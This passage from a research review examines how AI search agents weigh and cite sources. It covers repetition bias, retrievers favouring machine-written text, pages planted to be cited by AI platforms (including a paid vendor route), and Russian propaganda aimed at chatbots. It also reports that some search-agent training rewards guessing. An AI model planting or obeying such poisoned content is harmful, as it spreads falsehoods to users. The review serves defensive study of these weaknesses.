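| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Published 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | AI Overviews |
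| Amani and colleagues, replayed prompts | 2026 | GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek-v4-flash |
| *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* | Published October 2026 | Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, Wenxin and others |

Some of these audits are not fully independent because they drew on the same comparison website. Strauss and Yang both used conversations from it, and Allaham and Diakopoulos took many of their questions from it.

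### Does the search index or the model make the choice?

An unusual list of citations could come from the search index, which determines what an agent can find, or from the model, which writes the queries and selects what to cite. Most audits cover only the final list, so they can't separate the two. A few findings are clearer evidence for one or the other.

The index has its clearest effect on publishers that block Google's AI. Grossman and colleagues noticed that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC, the New York Times and Nature, although ordinary Google and AI Overviews each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a control that lets sites keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. This must partly explain why Gemini appears to favor less popular sites. Blocking Google-Extended doesn't stop AI Overviews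 from using a page, but AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary Google did. The study doesn't establish why.

The domains a platform cites most also depend heavily on its search index. Reddit's absence from Claude's top ten was already visible in the search results, before Claude chose what to cite. When Amani and colleagues sent the same prompts to every model, the platforms still favored different domains, so differences between their users don't fully explain the pattern. But each model wrote its own queries, which also affect what a search engine returns. Yang found that models from the same company cited very similar news outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99, while models from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Either a shared search system or shared training could explain this.

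Whether an AI system searches depends more on the model than on its search instructions. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping the instructions that OpenAI gives two of its models. Out of 1,000 prompts, the older model, o4-mini, searched for 634 with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's.

Models also cite a few sources from memory. About 5% of the links that ChatGPT cited in the donated conversations weren't in its search results, and Wikipedia dominated these.

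The tendency to cite the more popular search results is harder to explain. The model may favor well-known names, but it may also cite whatever the search engine lists first, and popular sites may often be listed first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give a model the same text in the same position and change only the name of the source.

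## What makes a language model believe one source over another?

In controlled experiments, researchers give a model documents that contradict each other, see which one its answer follows, then change one feature and ask again.

### Relevance counts for more than signs of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers searched Google for pages that answered yes and pages that answered no to 238 controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each trial, a model read one paragraph from each side and had to answer using only those two. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. If a paragraph is paired with ten opposing paragraphs, once in each order, and the model gives its answer in 14 of the 20 trials,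 its win rate is 70%.

The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. But adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised it substantially. Among the unedited paragraphs, those most similar to the question also tended to win, except when GPT-4 was answering.

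Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people consider important. The reliance on relevance is hard to defend, since announcing a topic adds no evidence. It is less clear that the models were wrong to ignore references. A language model had added these to finished paragraphs, so they weren't evidence that anyone had checked the claims, and a careful reader might have ignored them too.

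### How models rank invented sources

Wan's team didn't show the models web addresses or publication dates. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) instead kept the facts the same and changed the source. It tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 conflicts about invented people, places and things. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and another as August 14, 1987. The first might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the second from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. Because Kim and both sources are fictional, the models' training data couldn't have included her date of birth or information about either source.

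Source preference is a model's tendency to believe or cite a claim because of who supposedly made it. Schuster's team measured it as the change in the probability of an answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(answer A, sources shown) − P(answer A, sources hidden)

Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 55% when neither table names a source, perhaps because that table comes first. If the probability rises to 70% when the first table is attributed to the registry and the second to the user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any bias toward the date itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

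All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 models ranked both governments and newspapers above named people and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with a high circulation and users with many followers. The newspaper effect disappeared when the researchers labeled the same figures "Article ID", so the models weren't just favoring larger numbers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

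Models don't reliably report which sources they trust. Schuster and colleagues found that a model's stated preference significantly contradicted its behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan's team similarly found that when models rated how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings hardly predicted whether it would win against another paragraph.

### Repetition can outweigh authority

The preference for governments disappeared when the models saw a social media claim twice. That could happen because two people support the claim or simply because the text appears twice. Schuster's team separated these explanations by setting one government table against social media in three ways:

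| Condition | What social media contributes | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| One-table majority | One table that names two users | 6.2 |
| Repetition | The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |

In the first and third conditions, every model switched to the social media answer. In the second, the models still preferred the government's answer. Repeating one user's table changed the preference by 30 points, and crediting the second copy to someone else added only about four more. The models were responding mostly to the repetition, even though an unchecked copy adds no evidence. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

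Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a set of examples. They made a trainable copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and taught it to answer as the original would have if nothing had been repeated. Training minimized this quantity:

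0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second trains it to ignore repetition.

The team trained the copy on conflicts between newspapers and people, then tested it on government and social media sources, using a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

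This was a simple test because the repeated tables were identical, so a program could have deleted the extra copy. On the web, copies are often worded differently. A model trained to ignore repetition must still give weight to agreement between independent sources.

### When copies hide the evidence

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how paraphrases of a false claim affect agents that run their own searches. They took questions that the agents had answered correctly from Wikipedia, kept the original evidence, and added passages asserting a false answer. A single false passage overturned 29–48% of the correct answers, and eight paraphrases of it overturned 58–73%. Larger models did no better. With eight paraphrases, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave the false answer 63% of the time, compared with 61% for one with 7 billion.

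The paraphrases misled agents mostly by keeping them from seeing the original evidence. Each search returned only three passages, and an agent could search at most four times. The paraphrases filled the top places, and agents often stopped once they found an answer. Eight paraphrases misled agents 70–85% of the time when they didn't find the original evidence, but 25–34% of the time when they did, about the same as one paraphrase (27–39%).

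Repetition did little extra harm once these agents had the original evidence, but it swayed Schuster's models even when they had the government's table. The results may differ because Schuster's tables were equally plausible, while the false passages in *EchoSpec* stated an answer without supporting it.

A common way of training search agents makes the problem worse. It rewards only correct final answers and scores a wrong answer the same as declining to answer, so a model earns more reward on average by guessing. After Yang, Zeng and Li trained a model this way, it declined to answer 3–14% of questions whose evidence they had deleted, down from 47% before training.

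Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer backed by the original evidence, zero for declining a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. If an agent has found the evidence and its answer has a probability p of being right, it should answer only when:

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ at 0.5, for example, the agent should answer only if it is more than one-third likely to be right. The agent also earns a bonus for finding the original evidence, and trains on collections where the repeated claim is sometimes true and sometimes false. After this training, eight paraphrases misled the agents 29–31% of the time, 30–44 percentage points less often than they misled seven existing agents. But the trained agents still found the original evidence in only about a quarter of cases.

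### Named outlets, journals and shops

Tests with invented sources show how models treat a type of source, but agents mostly encounter real ones. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and did the same with research papers and products. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

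Many of these preferences depended on the subject. Models recommending papers for a seminar chose the one labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in 53% when the prompt gave its account name, @apfactcheck. Some models treated a source differently if they were given its age in years instead of its founding date. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could benefit from a respected outlet's reputation, because models tend to treat sources with similar-looking names alike.

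Another test used real news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of the left, center and right. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Switching the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked, and right-leaning articles were picked much more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found the same pattern in citations. They wrote 1,340 questions about news events and gave five models one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet for each. They scored the resulting citations as follows:

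citation preference index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

A score of 10 means 55 citations of left-leaning outlets for every 45 of right-leaning ones. The scores ranged from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B, and GPT-4o scored 9.2. Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the lean to the left. Swapping the names lowered the score by about the same amount again, so the models favored right-leaning outlets' articles labeled with left-leaning outlets' names.

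The models were poor at recognizing an article's politics from its text. GPT-4o identified the side 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 64% of the time from the article alone, somewhat better than chance. When Dai and colleagues ranked the same articles with ordinary retrieval methods, the rankings showed almost no political lean, so in this test the lean came from the language model.

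That may help explain why audits find so many left-leaning news citations, but it is much too small to be the only cause. In Yang's audit, OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets almost 50 times as often as right-leaning ones. A model that splits its citations 55 to 45 when given one article from each side wouldn't produce that ratio. The mix of articles the search returned probably mattered more.

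These results don't necessarily contradict Wan's finding that marks of credibility hardly affected models, because Wan's team tested cues within the text, such as references and tone, while the later studies tested an explicit label. A model may ignore a scholarly tone and still respond strongly to the words "New England Journal of Medicine". The later studies also used newer models, which may account for some of the difference. None of them ran both kinds of test on the same models.

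### Do current agents behave the same way?

Many of the models in these experiments were small, and most are now old. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and showed each item at every position in the list. All 12 agents favored Walmart and ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

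These preferences sometimes seemed to outweigh the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. If the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time. But a site counted as preferred because agents tended to select its items, and those items may have been better in ways the requirements didn't cover.

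In a cleaner test, Song and colleagues kept the items the same and swapped the sites' names. The table gives the number of percentage points by which a preferred site's name raised the selection rate, compared with an avoided site's name:

| Agent | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
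| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 4.1 | 11.8 |

All 12 agents showed an effect in the same direction in all three areas, though a few of the hotel results, including those for Gemini and Llama, weren't statistically significant. Large, recent models therefore also have source preferences, and within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger ones. But selecting a hotel is different from deciding whether a medical claim is true, and none of the 12 agents was a version of Claude.

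There is less evidence on repetition. Schuster's models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. A current agent that can reason and search again might notice that two pages share a source. But *EchoSpec* cites an audit in which deep research agents, which search at length before writing a report, treated paraphrases of one false claim as independent support. The weakness probably isn't limited to small models, but their figures don't show how large it is in the best current agents.

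### Can a prompt remove these preferences?

Telling models to be fair has mostly failed to make their choice of sources more balanced. When Khan's team told models not to favor any news source, their choices barely changed, and sometimes moved further toward left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai's team asked for unbiased citations, and also tried having the model analyze each article's politics first, but the political lean got stronger in nearly all cases. If a model treats an outlet as neutral and reliable, it might cite that outlet more when told to avoid bias, though neither team established that this was the reason.

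More specific instructions work better. When Khan's team had GPT-4.1-Nano choose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. The instruction gave the model a criterion to apply instead of telling it to disregard what it had learned about a source.

Song's team found a similar contrast in five models. Telling the models that a site's web address had no relation to a product's price made almost no difference. Telling them that the less-favored shop usually had low prices made them choose the favored shop less often, by 7 to 23 points. But this second instruction only replaces one preconception with another, which may be false. It also requires the developer to know in advance which source the model favors less.

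Removing the sources' names is more reliable, but Dai's team points out that without names, a model would be less able to tell reputable journalism from unverified claims. On the Tylenol question, it couldn't tell a medical society's statement from a supplement seller's blog rewritten in the same style.

### When is a source preference reasonable?

It is reasonable for a model to prefer one source over another when the source's name gives evidence of accuracy that the text doesn't. A civil registry is more likely than a random social media user to have somebody's date of birth right, so if nothing else separates the two claims, a model should follow the registry. For the same reason, it makes sense to prefer a medical journal on medicine but not on computer vision.

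The same preference becomes a prejudice if the model applies it where it has no bearing on accuracy, or if it outweighs better evidence. Schuster's team declined to recommend its models' ranking as an ideal. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than official bodies.

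An author's nationality alone could bias a language model's judgment, the University of Zurich reported, even though nationality is usually a poor reason to accept or reject a claim. The finding comes from *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), in which four models made 192,000 assessments of statements on political, social and health topics.

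A model can also develop a prejudice from a pattern that was useful in training. Song's team invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop sold the better product in 80% of the examples, the models learned to favor that shop. They later chose its product 70–75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. Favoring the shop would make sense if the models knew nothing about the products, but they could read the descriptions.

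Preferences for real shops are harder to judge. When a product's page gave no price, some agents justified choosing a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. The researchers then added the same acceptable price to both products, which should have made that reason irrelevant. Qwen3.5-27B's selection of the preferred shop fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. This doesn't prove that the remaining preference was irrational, because it could have had another basis, such as an assumption about better delivery. Tulu-3-8B's rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so most of its preference probably came from assumptions about price.

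The news experiments leave a similar uncertainty, because a preference for a left-leaning outlet might reflect its politics, its record of accuracy or both. Neither Khan's nor Dai's team checked which articles were more accurate, so their results show that source names influence models but not how often this influence leads to a false answer.

### Training models to use credibility

Developers could also supply a credibility rating with each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labeled documents high, medium or low. Their rule starts with how relevant a document is, lowers the rating if the document is old, then caps it at the reliability of the source:

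credibility = min(relevance adjusted for age, source reliability)

A recent and highly relevant article from an unreliable site therefore gets a low rating.

Models without special training used these labels inconsistently. The researchers tested them on 480 multiple-choice news questions. Real articles were labeled high, and articles that language models had written to support a wrong answer were labeled low. The labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23% to 41% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43% to 28%. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on about 15,000 examples with answers that explained how to use the labels. Given the same labels, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 61%, while the ordinary version scored 32%.

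Pan and colleagues created the false articles in this test themselves, so the credibility labels were always right. The results show that a model can learn to follow accurate credibility ratings, but they don't show that it can work out which sources are credible.

Another option is to apply the ratings before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a reliability score for its type of source. A blog with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.45, which ranks it below a medical guideline with a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which scores 0.54. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of good results in the top five from 48% to 72%. The method needs accurate information about each source, and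 the test assumed that unreliable sources could be identified. It also gives every source of the same type the same reliability score, so it can't account for a careful blog or a mistaken government page.

Neither method checks whether sources are independent, so three copies of a highly rated report could get three high ratings. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that the rewards used to train several well-known search agents don't explicitly account for independence or conflict between sources. It proposes training separate models to score independence, conflict, and whether the citations support the answer, so that these scores can serve as rewards.

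Training can also weaken a model's existing preference. When products were equally suitable, three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time. After Song's team retrained them on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50–52% of the time. This is good for shopping, where the user wants the best product from any shop. Similar training would be bad for a medical assistant, because a model that learned to give equal weight to the WHO and an anonymous forum would lose a useful clue about which is more likely to be right.

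## Do machine-written and planted pages displace better sources?

A model can only compare the pages its search returns. Those pages may not include a better source if the retriever ranks machine-written text above human-written text, or if someone has published a large number of pages on the subject for AI systems to cite.

### The first evidence of source bias

In retrieval research, source bias is the tendency to rank machine-written text above equally relevant human-written text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every text in two human-written collections, one of 5,183 scientific abstracts and the other of 109,739 Wikipedia passages. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the collections' usual test queries. Each relevant original now had a rewrite with the same meaning,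 so an unbiased retriever should have ranked the original above its rewrite about half the time.

For the scientific abstracts, the table shows how often a relevant text of each kind came first:

| Ranking method | Original first | Rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| BM25 (matches words) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
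| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (neural, re-ranks BM25's results) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

The two older methods, which count matching words, tended to rank the originals higher, while the neural methods, which compare meaning, tended to rank the rewrites higher. ChatGPT's rewrites of the abstracts had a similar advantage with the neural methods. The gap was smaller further down the list, so an agent that read five results would be less affected than one that read only the first.

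People compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of pairs, and equally good in 86% of pairs from one collection and 90% from the other.

Because the rewrites kept the original meaning, an agent that read a rewrite instead of the original should have reached much the same answer, though the human author would have lost the citation. Source bias makes answers less accurate only when the machine-written page is worse than the page it displaces. The experiment didn't test that case, although a retriever with the same bias could rank a fluent but mistaken page above a correct one.

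### Do retrievers overrate predictable text?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds a text to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wordᵢ | the words before it))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. Most neural retrievers are built from language models, and the researchers suggested that these retrievers match predictable text to a query more easily.

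Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and the retrieval model ANCE gave those rewrites higher relevance scores. In all three collections, the correlation between relevance score and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was below −0.8. But this was a correlation between averages at each temperature, which can be strong even when perplexity has little effect on any one document's score.

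Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression to estimate how perplexity affects a document's relevance score. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote the document, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and they called it relatively weak.

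Even those ten results depend on the doubtful assumption that perplexity explains the whole gap in average scores between human-written and machine-written text. With only two kinds of author, the method amounts to dividing that gap by the gap in average perplexity. But the rewrites may have differed in other ways that raise retrievers' scores. For example, the 2023 study had already suggested that machine-written text stays closer to its main topic.

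Later work found less support for perplexity as the main cause. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared retrievers before and after different kinds of training. In one test, they reattached a word-predicting component to trained retrievers to measure each text's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to the retriever itself. They reported that perplexity agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

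### Retrievers learn the preference in training

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections that paired human texts with machine rewrites. They weighted the top five places with the same discount as α-nDCG, 1/log₂(1 + position), and calculated:

preference = human texts' share of the weight − machine texts' share of the weight

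A list with machine texts in first, third and fifth place scores −0.28, and negative scores mean that machine text ranked higher. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages had negative scores on all 14 collections, though some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight had mixed results, and one general-purpose model, BCE, favored human writing on 12 of the 14. Source bias is therefore common in retrievers trained mainly on such examples, but it isn't a general property of neural search.

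The clearest evidence that training makes retrievers favor machine text comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested retrievers before and after training them on relevance. Before this training, a model called SimCSE favored human text on 13 of the 14 collections. After it was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a widely used set of queries with passages labeled as relevant, it favored machine text on 13 collections and neither kind on the other. Xion and Nejdl likewise found that training on MS MARCO consistently moved rankings toward machine text.

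Something in the training examples must therefore teach retrievers to favor machine-like writing. In MS MARCO, the passages labeled relevant are somewhat more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to favor these features will also favor the rewrites. But predictability can explain only a little of this preference, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03 across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents.

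To test the explanation, Huang's team changed the irrelevant examples used in training. When these were passages relevant to other queries, and so similar in style to the relevant ones, the average preference was −0.023, compared with −0.097 for the standard mix of examples. But the less biased retriever was worse at finding relevant passages. *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark that mixes human and machine text, also found a trade-off between good ranking and low source bias.

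Another fix needs no retraining. The researchers averaged the difference between the vectors of machine texts and their human twins, which gave them a direction, n, that represents machine-like writing. They then removed that component from each passage's vector, v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

On five collections, this cut ANCE's average preference for machine text by 90% and the other four retrievers' by between 33% and 52%.

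All these experiments used public retrievers. Commercial search engines also use links, clicks and site quality, so the bias could be weaker or absent in their results.

Even if a retriever favors machine-written text, the model that reads the results may not. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* told three models whether a human or a machine had written each document, and found that models can favor documents labeled as human-written when citing sources for their answers. However, few pages on the open web carry such a label.

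### Is there a loop?

Source bias could reinforce itself. An AI system writes a page, a search engine ranks it highly, an agent cites it, and somebody publishes the agent's answer as another page. After four rounds, the next agent could find five pages that all go back to the first. Xion and Nejdl found that training retrievers on machine-written text gave them a pronounced preference for it, so retrievers might also become more biased as such text fills the web.

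Some evidence suggests that AI search already cites machine-written pages more readily than human-written ones. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google AI Overviews on health, money and other "Your Money or Your Life" queries. The Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even among documents with similar search ranks. The difference was greatest near the top of the rankings.

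Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't in the search results the researchers had retrieved. Those pages may have come from searches that an outside auditor can't see. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that, according to Google, AI Overviews can run several related searches of their own. The cause of the difference could therefore be the retriever, the model or the queries.

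AI Overviews may cite AI-written pages because they are more likely to answer common questions directly, so the result doesn't show a preference for machine writing itself. An audit of real pages also has to identify which ones a machine wrote. Dai and colleagues created their own rewrites partly because they considered it impossible to identify machine text reliably. Kakimov's team measured who wrote the cited pages but not whether those pages displaced better ones.

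AI-invented references also enter the scientific literature on a large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in papers from 2025 were to works that don't exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. The study does not show how often search agents then repeat them.

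An invented disease made its way from fake papers into AI answers and a medical journal. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström posted two fake papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition that doesn't exist. One included a statement that the entire paper was made up. According to ThePrint, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as real by mid-April 2024, within weeks of the posting, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. Researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the fake papers in the journal Cureus.

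NDTV took the citation of these fake papers as a sign that some researchers rely on AI-generated references. Smithsonian Magazine drew the safer conclusion that the researchers who cited the papers hadn't read them. The case shows that a fake source can be cited in a peer-reviewed journal, which would make it look more trustworthy to the next agent. It doesn't prove that a chatbot passed the error on, because the researchers could have found the papers through an ordinary search. The chatbots changed their answers after Osmanovic Thunström explained the experiment publicly.

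### Pages published to be cited

Osmanovic Thunström was running a test, but businesses and governments also publish pages to influence AI answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* measured how often this works. Its researchers published 27 articles about an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an existing subject. They questioned ten AI platforms for a week in April 2026 and checked the answers for links to the articles and for distinctive details planted in the text.

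| Subject of the articles | Platforms that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns count only answers given on or after the day a platform first cited an article. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

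Platforms varied widely in how they used the planted articles. On the invented concept, Grok repeated a planted detail in 53% of its later answers and ChatGPT did so in 10%, while Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers without repeating any of the details. DeepSeek never cited the articles on any subject. An answer could repeat a detail with a warning that it might be false, so the repetition rates are an upper limit on how often the platforms presented the planted details as true.

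The researchers suggest that existing pages made the opinion articles less likely to be cited. That can't fully explain the result for the product, because nobody had written about it before either. But shoppers usually ask which product to buy, so pages about real products probably competed with the planted ones.

Publishing on the sites that AI systems cite is often easy. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites each platform cited most let ordinary users post. A system that treats a whole site as reliable may therefore be relying on anyone with an account there. Vendors also sell this kind of publishing. Researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and an AI platform cited one of the resulting pages within an hour. One purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such services succeed.

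### State propaganda

Some governments and their supporters publish false stories on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that Pravda, a Moscow-based network, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

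A newer test was more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, they asked six chatbots with web access one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed one of its historic monasteries, which Russia had actually shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

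NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time.

NPR compared how often chatbots and ordinary search engines failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

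The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though the comparison favored the search engines. A page of results passed if it had just one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood, even if the user would have had to pick it out from several that did. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so most of the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they handled the pages rather than from finding better ones. Bad sources may still have done some harm, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful answers did.

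Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context. One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR was strict. It attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped early could have believed the story.

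The test covered only 15 stories, all in English, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported a similar result for ten Western chatbots, which failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. But this was also a NewsGuard audit, so it isn't fully independent confirmation of NPR's result.

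### What agents do when the evidence is bad

Audits of the live web can't control what an agent finds. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a simulator that wrote a new document for every query. They could make a document look untrustworthy, make it irrelevant, or fill it with factual errors, without changing the other two properties. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

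Several systems ignored obvious signs that a source might be unreliable. Search-R1, a small open-weight agent, answered 78–80% of questions correctly whether its documents seemed to come from reliable sites or known fake-news sites. The suspicious documents were still accurate, so ignoring the signs did no harm in this test, but it would be dangerous with planted pages. OpenAI's models were more cautious. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 22.5% of the time when every source looked untrustworthy, up from 14.0%.

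False documents misled agents more than irrelevant ones did. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers 34% of the time when every document was irrelevant and 59% of the time when every document was relevant but false. An agent can tell that a page about football doesn't answer a medical question, but it needs other evidence to reject a false medical page.

To credit agents for admitting ignorance when the evidence was bad, Rousseau and colleagues gave a correct answer 1 point and a wrong one zero. An agent that declined to answer, or ran out of searches, got 1 − ρ, where:

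ρ = share of trustworthy documents × share of relevant documents × share of accurate documents

If every document is false, ρ is zero and declining to answer earns full credit. When one property was at its worst, GPT-5-nano with medium effort was correct on 41% of questions but scored 0.84 because it usually avoided guessing, while Search-R1 was correct on 35% and scored only 0.37.

These systems were small, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. The simulator also returned one document at a time, so an agent never saw a true page and a false one in the same results. Rousseau's team contrasted its simulator with tests that imitate deliberate attacks, such as one by Chen, Ren and colleagues (June 2026) that measures whether agents endorse manipulated web content.

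### Why subjects with few pages are most exposed

Planted pages compete with honest ones for a limited number of places in search results. Suppose a search returns five pages chosen at random from those that match the query. If three planted pages and two honest ones match, the agent reads all three planted pages. If three planted pages and 297 honest ones match, it sees a planted page in only about one search in twenty. Real search engines don't choose at random, but a planted page still has less competition on an obscure subject.

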